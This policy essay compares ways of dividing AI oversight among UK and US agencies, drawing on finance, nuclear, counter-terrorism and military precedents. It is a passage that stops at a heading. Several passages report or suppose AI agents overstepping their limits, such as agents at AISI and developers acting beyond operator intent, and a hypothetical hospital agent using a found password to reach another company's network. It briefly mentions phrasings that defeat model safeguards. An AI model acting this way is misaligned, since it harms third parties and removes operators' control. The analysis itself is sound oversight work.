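A new agency would also create new boundaries between regulators. It would either take over medical AI, separating it from other medical devices, or share responsibility for it with the medicines regulator. Simon's two imaginary reports on schoolchildren's health illustrate the same difficulty. The committee's plan would create a further overlap, because developers of powerful models would have to submit them to AISI for testing while the new body also tested systems. Somebody would have to decide which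 result counts if the two conflict.

A central office serving the existing regulators would be less disruptive. Policy Connect's *An Ethical AI Future* proposes a national AI centre that would convene the sector regulators, perhaps by leading the DRCF, and look for gaps and overlaps between them. If 13 regulators each deal with five large developers, they need 65 links, but they need only 18 if every regulator and developer deals with the central office instead. The office could also collect the reports from the clinic, the bank and the car, and ask the developer one set of questions.

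But it could only ask unless Parliament gave it powers over developers, and Policy Connect does want the centre to have strong regulatory authority. With such powers, a central office would differ from a new agency mostly in that the sector regulators would keep their own cases. The regulators told MPs in February 2026 that they needed closer cooperation and more money, according to Computer Weekly. They could be expected to prefer this, since they might lose work to a new agency, but they are right that regulatory powers are of little use without staff to exercise them.

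Parliament could instead put duties on developers. Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*, explains that the Joint Committee wants everyone in the supply chain to exercise due diligence over high-risk systems, with duties that depend on each company's role and the seriousness of the risk. Developers would also have to give deployers enough information to do their own checks. The most direct remedy for this example is a duty to correct known flaws and warn every customer, which would help the clinic, the bank and the driver at once, even if no regulator had connected the three cases.

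A duty still needs someone to enforce it, so it can only complement the other two remedies. Like any national rule, it would be hard to enforce against a developer with no presence in Britain. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee notes that companies based in the United States and China develop most of the most advanced models.

On 18 November, the same committee proposed dividing responsibility by kind of work, a scheme described in Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. Ministers would decide which risks society should accept, AISI would supply the technical evidence, and a new regulator, separate from AISI, would enforce the limits. The regulator could require independent checks of a developer's safety claims, pause risky training, prohibit a release or suspend a service.

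This keeps scarce testers together and lets voters hold ministers responsible for the choice of limits. Its weak point is the handover from AISI to the regulator. As in the model by Qian and colleagues, an enforcement order has to match the details of the test result, and the regulator would need enough engineers of its own to understand AISI's findings.

### The government's position

The government had once promised part of this. In the King's Speech of July 2024, it said it would seek to legislate on the most powerful models. Society for Computers & Law's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* describes a later reply in which the government agreed that AI-specific legislation was needed and said it would give AISI a statutory basis.

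By September 2026 the government's position had become less definite. In a letter to the chair of the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, Narayan (2026) wrote only that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". In October he said, "We will legislate wherever necessary." Society for Computers & Law reports that, in its formal reply to the Joint Committee in November, the government did not commit to an AI bill, a statutory oversight body or a statutory basis for AISI, but said it would keep the existing framework under review.

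In his October speech, Narayan compared the present with 1833, when Parliament created a factory inspectorate of four people for thousands of mills. Earlier laws had achieved little, he said, because the state could not enforce them. He concluded that a government needs expert institutions as well as laws. The comparison also weakens his position, because the factory inspectors could enter a mill and penalise its owner, whereas AISI has expertise but cannot enter a developer's premises without permission.

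### Soundness and conduct in finance

Financial regulators have the most experience of dividing work by something other than sector. In 1995 Michael Taylor, a former Bank of England official, proposed a "twin peaks" system in which two bodies would replace Britain's separate regulators for banks, insurers and investment firms. One would check firms' soundness (whether they can pay what they owe) and the other their conduct (how they treat customers). Soundness and conduct are aims as well as kinds of work, which is the looseness Simon complained of, but each body would cover every sector.

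Checking that banks are financially sound is largely confidential work for accountants and economists, while conduct cases need lawyers who can prove a breach in public. The two aims can also conflict, because a large fine for cheating customers may weaken a bank that is already short of money. A single regulator would settle that conflict privately, and perhaps always in favor of the same aim.

Australia adopted twin peaks in 1998, making the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA) responsible for soundness and the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC) responsible for conduct. In March 2001 the insurer HIH collapsed, owing as much as A$5.3 billion more than it had. A royal commission found that APRA had missed warning signs, although it blamed HIH's own management for the failure. APRA had lost experienced insurance supervisors during the reorganisation, and plans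 for new agencies tend to leave out losses of this kind.

No large Australian bank failed in the financial crisis of 2008, though a mining boom and government guarantees also helped. Ten years later, another royal commission found widespread misconduct, including charges for financial advice that customers never received. Dividing responsibility between two regulators had not prevented the misconduct, but it did make clear which one had to answer for it. The commission criticised ASIC for negotiating with banks when it should have taken them to court, but recommended keeping twin peaks, with a legal duty on the two regulators to cooperate and a new body to assess them.

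Britain first took the opposite approach. In 1997 the new Labour government announced that it would merge nine bodies into the Financial Services Authority (FSA), which would oversee both soundness and conduct. Ten years later, depositors queued to withdraw their savings from the bank Northern Rock, and the FSA's own auditors found serious failures in its supervision of the bank. In a later report on the near-collapse of Royal Bank of Scotland, the FSA admitted that it had given priority to conduct and put too few resources into checking whether banks were sound.

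The merger had also left responsibility for a failing bank split among three bodies. The FSA supervised Northern Rock, but only the Bank of England could lend it emergency money, and the Treasury had to approve the use of public funds. Members of Parliament who investigated the run complained that nobody had clearly been in charge.

In 2013 Britain adopted a form of twin peaks. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), now part of the Bank of England, oversees the soundness of banks and insurers, and the FCA oversees conduct. The PRA can stop the FCA from acting in ways that would threaten financial stability. This power fits the rule that Simon thought defensible, since banks know whose instruction prevails, but it also gives soundness more weight than conduct in the worst cases.

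Individual countries' histories can support almost any conclusion. The Netherlands had adopted the twin peaks model by 2002 and still had to nationalise a large bank in 2008. Studies comparing many countries should be more informative, but their findings conflict.

*A Cross-Country Analysis of the Bank Supervisory Framework and Bank Performance* (Barth, Nolle and colleagues, 2003) used data on more than 2,300 banks in 55 countries and found at most a weak relationship between the structure of supervision and bank performance. *Is One Watchdog Better Than Three?* (Čihák and Podpiera, 2006) used assessments of countries against international supervisory standards. Countries with a single regulator did better on insurance and securities and were more consistent across sectors, but they did not employ significantly fewer staff. *The economic crisis: Did supervision architecture and governance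 matter?* (Masciandaro, Pansini and Quintyn, 2013) compared about a hundred countries and found that economies with more unified supervision held up worse in the crisis.

The last two results are compatible, since a regulator can meet every written standard and still miss a crisis. But none of these studies can show that structure caused the difference. Governments choose their regulatory structures, and a country with a large and complicated financial sector may be more likely both to merge its regulators and to suffer in a crisis. Too few countries had twin peaks to test it fairly.

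The studies give little reason to expect that merging AI regulators would by itself improve oversight or save staff. The FSA's experience does suggest that if one AI agency handled both everyday complaints about chatbots and rare, catastrophic risks, the complaints could absorb most of its staff because they would arrive daily. Separate budgets within the agency might prevent this as effectively as separate agencies would.

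### Promotion and safety in the same hands

Promoting an industry and regulating its safety are harder to combine than soundness and conduct. From 1954, the US Atomic Energy Commission had to promote civilian nuclear power, license reactors and regulate their safety. By the early 1970s, critics accused it of going easy on the industry it was trying to build up. Its researchers had doubts about the emergency cooling systems meant to prevent a meltdown, and the commission had discouraged them from speaking openly. Congress abolished the commission in 1974, giving research and development to one successor and safety to another, the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

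The Minerals Management Service, part of the US Interior Department, leased the seabed to oil companies, collected billions of dollars a year from them and inspected their rigs. On 20 April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig killed 11 people and caused a major oil spill. Within a month the interior secretary ordered that the agency be broken up. By October 2011 separate bodies handled revenue, leasing and safety.

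The reason for separating such tasks is that people can see the results of promotion but not the accidents that safety work prevents. Suppose skipping a check brings in $20 million sooner but adds half a percentage point to the chance of a $10 billion accident. The expected loss is $50 million, which outweighs the gain. Yet 199 times out of 200, the official who skips the check sees only the gain, and so does the minister who decides whether the official advances.

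Separation does not always solve the problem. After the accident at the Three Mile Island reactor in 1979, a presidential commission found that the old promotional attitude still influenced the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which had inherited much of its staff from the Atomic Energy Commission. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2016 that the new offshore safety bureau had not corrected long-standing weaknesses in its investigations and enforcement. In *Structured to Fail?*, Christopher Carrigan (2017) finds that American regulators with several purposes tend to perform worse, but he doubts that this explains Deepwater Horizon. The Minerals Management Service already kept its revenue staff largely apart from its offshore staff, and both parties in Washington wanted more drilling. If he is right, the break-up changed the agency's structure when the problem was a political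 choice.

These cases are relevant to AI because the same officials often promote and test it. Narayan was minister for AI opportunities before he became AI minister. He now holds posts in the business department and the Cabinet Office, and he speaks for AISI in Parliament. CAISI, the American testing centre, is part of the Commerce Department, whose job is to help American companies grow. In late 2026, 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* announced that the prime minister would chair a cabinet committee to realise AI's opportunities and manage it safely.

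A cabinet can reasonably weigh the two aims against each other, because elected politicians have to do so somewhere. The greater danger is that officials might soften a test result before ministers or the public see it. A testing body therefore needs the right to publish its findings, a budget that does not depend on the industry's growth, and a head whom the minister for that industry cannot easily dismiss.

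For now, a bias toward promotion can do less harm at AISI than it could at the Atomic Energy Commission, which could license reactors, because AISI cannot approve or prohibit anything. The harm would grow if Parliament let AISI approve models, which is a good reason to follow the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee and give enforcement to a separate regulator. But the committee also hopes that British skill in testing will become an export industry. A tester that sells its services to developers has a reason to please them, so the companies that export these services should not also judge models for the British state.

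AISI has a similar conflict when its own work goes wrong. *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026), a statement of 7 September, listed AISI with OpenAI and Anthropic among the organisations whose AI agents had acted beyond what their operators intended. To its credit, AISI stopped the work, investigated itself and published the results. But aviation authorities rightly give accident investigations to a separate body, because an investigator may find that the regulator was at fault.

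Moving AISI away from ministers who promote AI would still leave it dependent on developers for access to their models. If developers can withdraw that access after a harsh report, AISI has a reason to be lenient. Only a legal right to test the models would remove that reason.

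## Dividing by threat

For a few dangers, testers need to know the right answers as well as have a legal right to test models. If a model describes how to build part of a nuclear weapon, someone who has never designed one can't tell whether the description is correct, and the law bars most of the people who can tell from discussing it. Governments therefore tend to assign responsibility for each of the gravest threats to an authority that already has the necessary secrets, specialists and legal powers.

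### Tests that need a security clearance

American law treats the design of nuclear weapons as secret from the moment somebody works it out, even if they have never worked for the government. Much of the expertise in these weapons is in the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the Energy Department, and its three weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia. According to the Future of Life Institute's *US Federal Agencies*, Congress established NNSA in 2000, and the agency maintains the weapons stockpile, works against the spread of nuclear weapons and responds to nuclear emergencies. NNSA is an M-form organisation in Qian and colleagues' sense, because the people who look for the danger and the people who would respond to it report to the same head.

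To test a model for nuclear danger, laboratory staff write questions with secret answers, run the model on computers isolated from outside networks, and compare its replies with what they know. A confident but wrong reply may do little harm, but only they can recognise it. They then have to tell the developer what to block without revealing why. In 2025 NNSA and Anthropic described one way to do this. NNSA's experts listed signs that a conversation about nuclear matters was dangerous, and Anthropic built a filter from the list. In a trial on artificial questions, the filter caught about 95 per cent of the dangerous ones and flagged none of the harmless ones.

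Biology is less secret, and scientists publish most of what they learn about diseases, so a private firm can write many of the test questions. It is harder to find a laboratory where people can safely and legally try out a model's answers. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the Agriculture Department decide which American laboratories may hold the most dangerous pathogens. In 2024 OpenAI and Los Alamos announced tests that used harmless tasks, such as growing and separating cells, to measure how much a model helps people with laboratory work. Scientists with security clearances can go further, because they may know which methods foreign weapons programmes tried and recognise one if a model suggests it.

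In chemistry, a civilian body can do a lot without such secrets. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a set of 600 questions that Scale AI developed with CAISI, the American testing centre. (CAISI became CAISSI in 2026, when the government adopted the term "super intelligence" for AI.) Scale tested about 30 models, which got roughly half the questions right. The best got about two thirds. Even when a model recognised that a question might have a harmful purpose, it usually answered. Scale keeps the questions private so that developers can't train their models on the answers.

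The case for a separate authority is strongest for nuclear weapons and weaker for chemical and biological threats. In all three areas, outsiders would find it hard to check the authority's work because of the same secrecy that makes the authority necessary.

### The American assignment of June 2026

In June 2026 President Trump signed two directives that assigned AI security tasks across the federal government. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of 2 June, covers cyber defence and models that are good at hacking. *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* mainly covers how military and intelligence agencies buy, secure and use AI.

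The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications and protects secret government networks. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, defends civilian federal networks and advises operators of power grids and other infrastructure. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, houses CAISI.

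| Authority | Main tasks | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Treasury | Form a clearinghouse with AI companies and infrastructure operators to find software flaws and decide which to repair first | Order, 2(d) |
| Treasury, NSA and CISA jointly | Develop a secret benchmark of models' cyber capabilities and a voluntary testing framework | Order, 3 |
| NSA Director | Decide which models are "covered frontier models" | Order, 3(a) |
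| CISA | Issue binding directives on the defence of civilian federal systems; help states, rural hospitals, community banks and utilities get defensive tools | Order, 2(c) |
| NIST | Advise on the benchmark and the framework | Order, 3 |
| Attorney General | Give priority to prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers | Order, 4 |
| Energy Department | No task in the order; under the memorandum, apply AI to national security, help companies protect their models and help plan secure computing centres | NSPM-11, 4(b)–(d) |
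| NSA Director and Director of National Intelligence | Propose standard methods for testing AI for national security | NSPM-11, 5(f) |

A developer first asks whether the framework covers its new model. If the NSA Director decides that it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. These partners get the model early so they can use it to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure. Developers take part voluntarily, and the relevant section of the order cannot be used to create a compulsory licence. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 4 August that the White House had finalised the framework, but the White House did not publish the text, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

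NSPM-11 also cancelled a memorandum that President Biden had signed in October 2024, which divided testing much more explicitly by threat. Biden's memorandum assigned secret tests of cyber capabilities to the NSA and tests of nuclear and radiological risk to the Energy Department. The Commerce Department's institute, now CAISSI, was the developers' main contact and was to run voluntary tests of whether models could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons, and whether they could act maliciously on their own. The public text of NSPM-11 is less specific, although it calls for a classified annex that might contain more detail. Neither of the June texts mentions nuclear, biological or chemical weapons.

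### An intelligence agency or a civilian one

In May, before the administration issued the order, Defense One (2026) reported that officials were debating whether to put the Commerce Department or the intelligence agencies in charge of evaluating models. The NSA was already testing Mythos, a model that Anthropic had kept from full public release. Jim Himes, a Democratic congressman, thought it would be "insane" not to give the NSA access to the most capable hacking tools.

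The main reason to choose the NSA is that its staff break into foreign networks, so they can judge whether a model's attack would succeed against a well-defended target. They also have secret knowledge of what foreign attackers can do. And a detailed public test of hacking ability could guide attackers.

Horizon reports that OpenAI and others in the industry wanted a civilian agency to do the evaluations. A week after the order, the press reported that the White House had told CAISI to stop publishing its results. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, objected in a letter of 26 June (Senator Budd's office, *CAISI Letter*, 2026). He argued that open results help researchers and developers, and that CAISI's published tests of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe ones. He praised the NSA's expertise and asked the White House to let the two agencies work together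 and to allow CAISI to publish as much as possible.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA Director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside has the knowledge to catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as those run by MITRE, act as independent assessors while government agencies keep the final decision. NIST would publish the currently undisclosed criteria for becoming a trusted partner. The research centres take no money from developers, but they work under contract to the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they would be more independent of the companies than of the NSA.

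The NSA also has a conflict of interest, because it uses software flaws to spy. According to press reports, it exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows for more than five years before warning Microsoft. By then somebody had stolen its tool for doing so, and attackers built that tool into the WannaCry ransomware, which disrupted hospitals across England in May 2017. An agency that benefits from unrepaired flaws may be slow to warn the public about a model that is good at finding them.

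Separating the details of a test from its conclusion could settle much of this dispute. A method of attack should stay secret, but every hospital would benefit from knowing that a model can break into a typical hospital network. The NSA could run the most sensitive cyber tests and CAISSI could publish the conclusions, which is close to what Budd wanted. Horizon notes that the two agencies already work together on evaluations. But the NSA would have to agree to release each conclusion, and it will sometimes have a reason to refuse.

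The NSA's role has grown since June. In August, Defense One (2026) reported that an NSA official, Kosiba, described "a lot of conversations" with the companies that build the most advanced models but did not disclose whether any had given the agency an unreleased model. CAISSI has grown weaker. It was renamed after President Trump ordered agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). By November it had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Two former officials told the AP that the White House had recently asked CAISSI's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear officials there could alter or suppress findings to please the industry, while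 others think being closer to the president could bring CAISSI more money.

### If the next jump is in biology

The June order reflects a problem the White House had just faced. When Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, Mythos's ability to find and exploit software flaws alarmed the banks, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called in the heads of the largest ones the same day. The Treasury had done little on AI policy until then. Two months later it was responsible for a clearinghouse for software flaws in every sector, and Horizon found little public information about which Treasury offices would do the work. CISA, which has a central role in the same effort, had lost about a third of its staff in a year.

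Suppose the next surprising model is mediocre at hacking but can guide a beginner through difficult laboratory work with a dangerous virus. It would not be a covered model, because the benchmark measures only cyber capabilities. If the developer told the government anyway, CAISI would be the natural first contact, since it has agreements with developers and a mandate to test for biological risk. For secret tests, CAISI would have to turn to the weapons laboratories. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, suggested in 2025 that the Energy Department, the Defense Department or the intelligence agencies could evaluate such risks themselves.

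If the tests confirmed the danger, more authorities would have to act. The FBI would investigate anyone who tried to misuse the model. The CDC and the Agriculture Department would check the laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens, and somebody would have to warn the companies that make DNA to order. The Department of Health and Human Services would prepare hospitals and medicines, and would be the most plausible lead authority once people fell ill, but neither June text gives it a task and it is not a recipient of NSPM-11. The Treasury, which co-leads the present effort, would have little to contribute.

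The timetable would not fit either. The framework gives the government up to 30 days with a model before trusted partners get it. A few weeks' head start helps with software flaws because engineers can fix many in that time. Health authorities can't protect a population from a new virus that quickly. Even the first COVID-19 vaccines took about eleven months from the publication of the virus's genome to authorisation. Governments would have to rely much more on stopping the model from giving dangerous help, and a voluntary framework is a weak way to do that.

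Nobody knows whether such a model is close. Horizon reports that Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, expects biology to have its own "Mythos moment" soon and that many others are sceptical. A government can name a provisional lead authority for each foreseeable threat without settling that question. The list could fit on a page and be changed later. Without a named lead, officials could spend the first weeks after a discovery deciding who is in charge, as partly happened in the spring of 2026.

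### A threat without an owner

Loss of control means that an AI system does things its operators did not ask for and cannot reliably stop. No established American agency is responsible for it the way NNSA is responsible for nuclear weapons. NSPM-11 requires military and intelligence agencies to use AI systems they can monitor and correct, but this applies only to the systems those agencies use.

NIST, NSA and CISA took a first step in October 2026 with *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), voluntary guidance mainly for organisations that train and evaluate highly capable agents. It defines a control incident as one in which AI agents take significant actions that nobody instructed and that break the limits their operator set. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the AI system is the source of a control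 incident, whereas a computer system is the target of an ordinary cyber incident, though an event can be both.

In the invented case, the hospital's agent decided by itself to use a password it had found in an email. That would be a control incident for the hospital and a cyber incident for the freight company. If an attacker had hidden an instruction in that email, it would no longer be a control incident, because the agent would have been following the attacker's orders. The freight company would see the same login either way, and responsibility would depend on a cause that investigators might need weeks to establish.

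The reporting rules differ too. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, companies must report some cyber incidents to CISA by law, but under the guidance they can choose whether to share information on control incidents with CAISSI and the NSA. If an agent escapes its limits inside a developer's own servers and harms nobody else, the developer may not have to tell any federal authority. California's SB 53 covers some such incidents, but those reports go to the state. NIST may also divide its general guidance on AI incidents into one part for cybersecurity and another for misuse, malfunction and unintended actions, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

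RedState's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026) reports that President Trump's Super Intelligence Force, which the Director of National Intelligence chairs, commissioned a study of three areas: cybersecurity and infrastructure, biosecurity, and model control and accountability. But the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, which is doing the study, can only give advice.

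Loss of control fits badly into a division by threat because threat authorities usually look for an enemy and treat companies as partners or possible victims. NSPM-11, for instance, calls for partnerships with "willing" companies to protect their technology. When a developer's own system is the danger, the authority has to inspect the developer and perhaps stop its work, which is more like aviation safety regulation than counterintelligence.

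Loss of control is also a cause of harm, while most of the other threats on the list are kinds of harm. An agent that ignores its limits might break into a network, move money or operate machinery. If a different authority handles each result, none may study why agents ignore their limits. CAISSI's work comes closest to that question, but it has $10 million a year and no power to inspect anyone. CISA has legal powers over cyber incident reporting but little knowledge of how developers train models. The NSA could trace an agent through other people's networks, but it would be a strange choice for publicly inspecting American companies.

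### Several threats under one roof

Britain put the testing for most of these threats in one body, the AI Security Institute (AISI). It has teams for cyberattacks, chemical and biological misuse, crime, AI systems that act on their own, and systems that manipulate people. Other teams test developers' safeguards and study how to keep models under control. AISI is an example of dividing by function, since its work is testing, and it divides by threat only to organise its staff.

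Britain therefore has a body responsible for loss of control, at least for research. AISI's teams can also share results more easily. Testers sometimes find a way of phrasing requests that gets past all of a model's safeguards at once, so that the model helps with both hacking and biology. At AISI, one team can tell the others the same day. An NSA tester would first have to realise that the Energy Department needed to know, and then get permission to tell it. If the next jump in capabilities is in biology, AISI's director can also move staff and computers between teams, while the United States might need a new executive order.

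Britain has also handled the dispute about intelligence agencies differently. Its AISI is a civilian body that publishes much of its work, but it can draw on intelligence expertise. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that AISI works with the National Cyber Security Centre, part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, and that a former chief AI officer of GCHQ became AISI's interim director.

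Transformer adds that OpenAI's documentation for its 5.6 model and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable credit AISI with finding several vulnerabilities and CAISI with none. This is only weak evidence in favor of Britain's structure, because AISI's budget is about eight times CAISI's, according to the Associated Press, and CAISI may have reported problems that the developers did not mention.

AISI brings the threats together only for testing, however. The National Cyber Security Centre helps victims of major cyberattacks, the UK Health Security Agency deals with outbreaks, and the police investigate crimes. Each has to act on what AISI finds, so responsibility is again divided by threat as soon as a test reveals something dangerous. A body that covers every threat may also assign most of its staff to the latest one, as Britain's Financial Services Authority did with conduct cases.

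### One threat across many agencies

In counter-terrorism, the United States has more experience of a threat that falls between agencies. Before 11 September 2001, it divided that work largely by region. The CIA followed suspects abroad and the FBI followed them at home. The FBI also kept its intelligence work apart from its criminal investigations.

The 9/11 Commission's 2004 report describes how two of the hijackers benefited from this division. The CIA tracked Khalid al-Mihdhar and Nawaf al-Hazmi to a meeting in Kuala Lumpur in January 2000. The two men flew to Los Angeles later that month. By March the CIA had information that Hazmi had gone there, but it did not put either man on the government's watchlist until late August 2001. The FBI office in New York then treated the search for Mihdhar as routine. When an FBI agent investigating the bombing of the USS Cole asked to join the search,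 headquarters refused because he worked on criminal cases.

The commission found that agencies abroad had watched for attacks on American targets there, while domestic agencies had waited for signs of terrorist cells at home. It concluded that "no one was looking for a foreign threat to domestic targets." An AI agent that breaks into another company's network on its own initiative could be missed for a similar reason, because cyber authorities mostly look for human attackers and sector regulators look for faulty products in their own sectors.

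On the commission's recommendation, the government created the National Counterterrorism Center (NCTC) in 2004 to cover one threat across all agencies. Analysts from the CIA, the FBI and elsewhere work there together and can search many agencies' databases. The centre also plans which agency should do what, but unlike a military command, it can't order them to carry out operations.

Five years later the NCTC missed a plot it had the information to recognise. In November 2009 a Nigerian banker told American officials in Abuja that he feared his son, Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab, had come under the influence of extremists in Yemen. The NCTC entered the son's name in its main database, but officials judged the evidence too weak to stop him flying. The NSA had separately learned that al-Qaeda's branch in Yemen was planning to use a Nigerian in an attack. A misspelling of Abdulmutallab's name led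 the State Department to think he had no American visa. On 25 December he boarded a flight from Amsterdam to Detroit with a bomb in his underwear. The bomb failed to explode properly, and passengers and crew overpowered him.

The White House review found that agencies had generally shared the relevant information but that nobody had put it together. Both the NCTC and the CIA's own counter-terrorism centre were supposed to analyse everything, so that one would catch what the other missed, but neither connected the information. The Senate Intelligence Committee counted fourteen failures across the government and found that the NCTC did not think it alone was responsible for piecing together all terrorist threats.

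A shared database was not enough because an analyst could find the report about a Nigerian in seconds only if they already suspected Abdulmutallab. Without a suspect, analysts would have to look for connections between reports, and a centre that receives 5,000 reports in a day has about 12.5 million possible pairs to check.

The creation of the NCTC therefore made intelligence easier to share but did not ensure that analysts would connect it. In 2000 the CIA had not passed on what it knew, whereas in 2009 the same analysts could have seen both reports. One failure can't show whether the centre was worth creating, especially since governments keep many of its successes secret. In 2010 the NCTC responded by setting up teams whose only job was to pursue faint leads to a conclusion. A centre for loss of control would need similar teams. It would also need the power to obtain developers' private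 logs, which NCTC analysts seldom have to think about, because the missing evidence would usually be in those logs.

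## How the United States military combines regional, functional and threat-based commands

American military commanders can give orders to the forces under them, whereas the National Counterterrorism Center could not order the CIA or the FBI to do anything. Since 1946, a single plan has set out each commander's responsibilities. The armed forces divide their work mainly by region and partly by function, and they also ask some commanders to coordinate the response to particular threats.

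The Unified Command Plan assigns areas and missions to combatant commands, headquarters that direct forces from several services (such as the Army and the Navy) under one senior officer. Feickert (2012), in *The Unified Command Plan and Combatant Commands*, describes the plan as a classified document that the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior military officer, prepares and updates every two years; the president approves it. Feickert listed nine commands in 2012, and there are now eleven.

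| Command | Area or function |
|---|---|
| Africa | Africa except Egypt |
| Central | The Middle East, Egypt, Central Asia and Pakistan |
| European | Europe, Russia, Turkey and the Caucasus |
| Indo-Pacific | The Pacific, East Asia, Australia and India |
| Northern | North America, and Greenland since 2025 |
| Southern | Central and South America and most of the Caribbean |
| Space | Everything more than 100 km above sea level |
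| Cyber | Operations in computer networks |
| Special Operations | Commandos and similar forces |
| Strategic | Nuclear weapons |
| Transportation | Moving troops and supplies |

The first seven commands are divided by region and the last four by function. Orders go from the president to the secretary of defence and then to the combatant commander. If two commands disagree, the secretary decides, and the president can overrule him. The Chairman advises both and passes on their orders, but by law he commands no forces. The services recruit, train and equip the troops the commands use.

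### Who may give which orders

Federal law gives each combatant commander combatant command authority over the forces assigned to the command. The commander can organise those forces, give them tasks and decide who reports to whom. The commander can delegate narrower kinds of control to subordinates but not this authority itself, so each assigned unit has one combatant commander responsible for it.

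Most large operations need forces from more than one command. For these operations, the secretary of defense names a supported commander, who has the main responsibility for the task, and supporting commanders, who help. The supported commander decides what help the task needs and when, while each supporting commander chooses the units and methods. If a supporting commander has too few forces to help everyone who asks, the secretary decides whose need comes first.

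The roles of supported and supporting commander apply to one task at a time, so two commanders may support each other on different tasks in the same week. Hart and Moore found that two people should not each be senior to the other on different assets that the same plan needs. The military avoids this problem by naming one supported commander for each task.

Coordinating authority is much weaker than command authority. An officer who has it can require other commanders to consult but cannot make them agree. If they fail to agree, the question goes to whoever appointed that officer. The military relies on coordinating authority for threats that cross several regions.

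### A server in Frankfurt

Suppose a militia in Iraq uses software on a rented server in Frankfurt to guide drones against American troops. Cyber Command's operators at Fort Meade in Maryland have found a way into the server. Iraq is in Central Command's area, Germany is in European Command's, and Maryland is in Northern Command's.

The secretary would probably make the head of Central Command the supported commander, because the aim is to protect troops in Iraq. Central Command would ask Cyber Command to disable the server at two in the morning, when Central Command's forces will raid the militia's workshop. Cyber Command would choose the method. It could delete the software, which would do lasting damage but might reveal the flaw that let the operators in, or flood the server with traffic for an hour.

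Northern Command has no part in this, even though the operators are in its area. Starting a military operation in a commander's area doesn't give that commander a claim over it, whereas in civilian oversight a developer's home country nearly always has one.

European Command is not attacking anything, but its commander may want to warn Berlin first because the command depends on bases in Germany and would have to deal with an angry German government. Central Command may fear that a warning would leak. Neither can overrule the other, so the secretary of defense has to decide, probably after hearing from the State Department and the intelligence agencies. According to press reports, officials had a similar argument in 2016, when Cyber Command was preparing to attack Islamic State's propaganda network, over whether to warn Germany and other allies that had some of the group's material on servers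 in their territory.

Another conflict may arise over the same server if the NSA is reading the militia's messages on it and wants to continue. One officer heads both the NSA and Cyber Command, so he can settle this himself. That saves time, but his superiors may never hear the two sides of the argument.

If the militia's software were spreading through military networks around the world, Cyber Command would instead be the supported commander, and the regional commands would help it.

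### From a failed exercise to a transport command

The armed forces have redrawn the plan many times. Transportation Command is the clearest case of a functional command that grew out of a demonstrated failure. In 1978 a government exercise called Nifty Nugget simulated a sudden war in Europe and the rush to send American troops there. The mobilisation and deployment plans failed, and the United States and its allies lost the simulated war.

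Each service had its own transport agency, and nobody could direct all of them. The Pentagon first tried to fix this in 1979 by creating a Joint Deployment Agency to coordinate their plans, but it could not give orders to the transport agencies or the services. The Navy resisted a closer merger, and in 1982 Congress prohibited one. Congress repealed the ban in 1986, and President Reagan created Transportation Command the following year.

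Even then, the services kept control of their transport in peacetime. The command moved about half a million people during the Gulf War of 1990–91. In 1992, fourteen years after the failed exercise, the secretary of defence gave it control in peacetime as well, making it the single manager. An exercise is weaker evidence than a war, but this one at least tested whether the plans worked together, which few studies of civilian regulators have done.

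### Lines on the map, and in the sky

The United States created Africa Command because of a problem with regional boundaries. Until 2007 European Command was responsible for most of Africa, Central Command for the Horn of Africa, Sudan and Egypt, and Pacific Command for Madagascar and nearby islands. During the conflict in Darfur, refugees and fighters crossed from Sudan into Chad, and so from Central Command's area into European Command's. President Bush announced a separate Africa Command in February 2007, and it became fully independent in October 2008.

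The change moved the boundaries without removing them. Sudan and Chad now have the same commander, but Egypt stayed with Central Command, so a boundary now separates Egypt from Libya. Another runs through the Gulf of Aden between Somalia and Yemen, where pirates and arms smugglers cross.

The Pentagon created Space Command in 1985 as a functional command. It closed the command in 2002 and gave its work to Strategic Command, at the same time as it created Northern Command to defend the country after the attacks of 2001. President Trump restored Space Command in 2019, partly because China and Russia were developing weapons against satellites. The restored command is officially regional, although much of its work is the same. This fits Simon's view that the difference between a place and a purpose depends largely on how one describes the larger organisation.

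Cyber Command began in 2010 as part of Strategic Command and became a full combatant command in 2018. Until then, its commander had to go through another four-star headquarters that was also responsible for nuclear weapons. By 2012, Feickert was reporting suggestions that threats such as cyber warfare might need their own command.

### Threats that belong to no region

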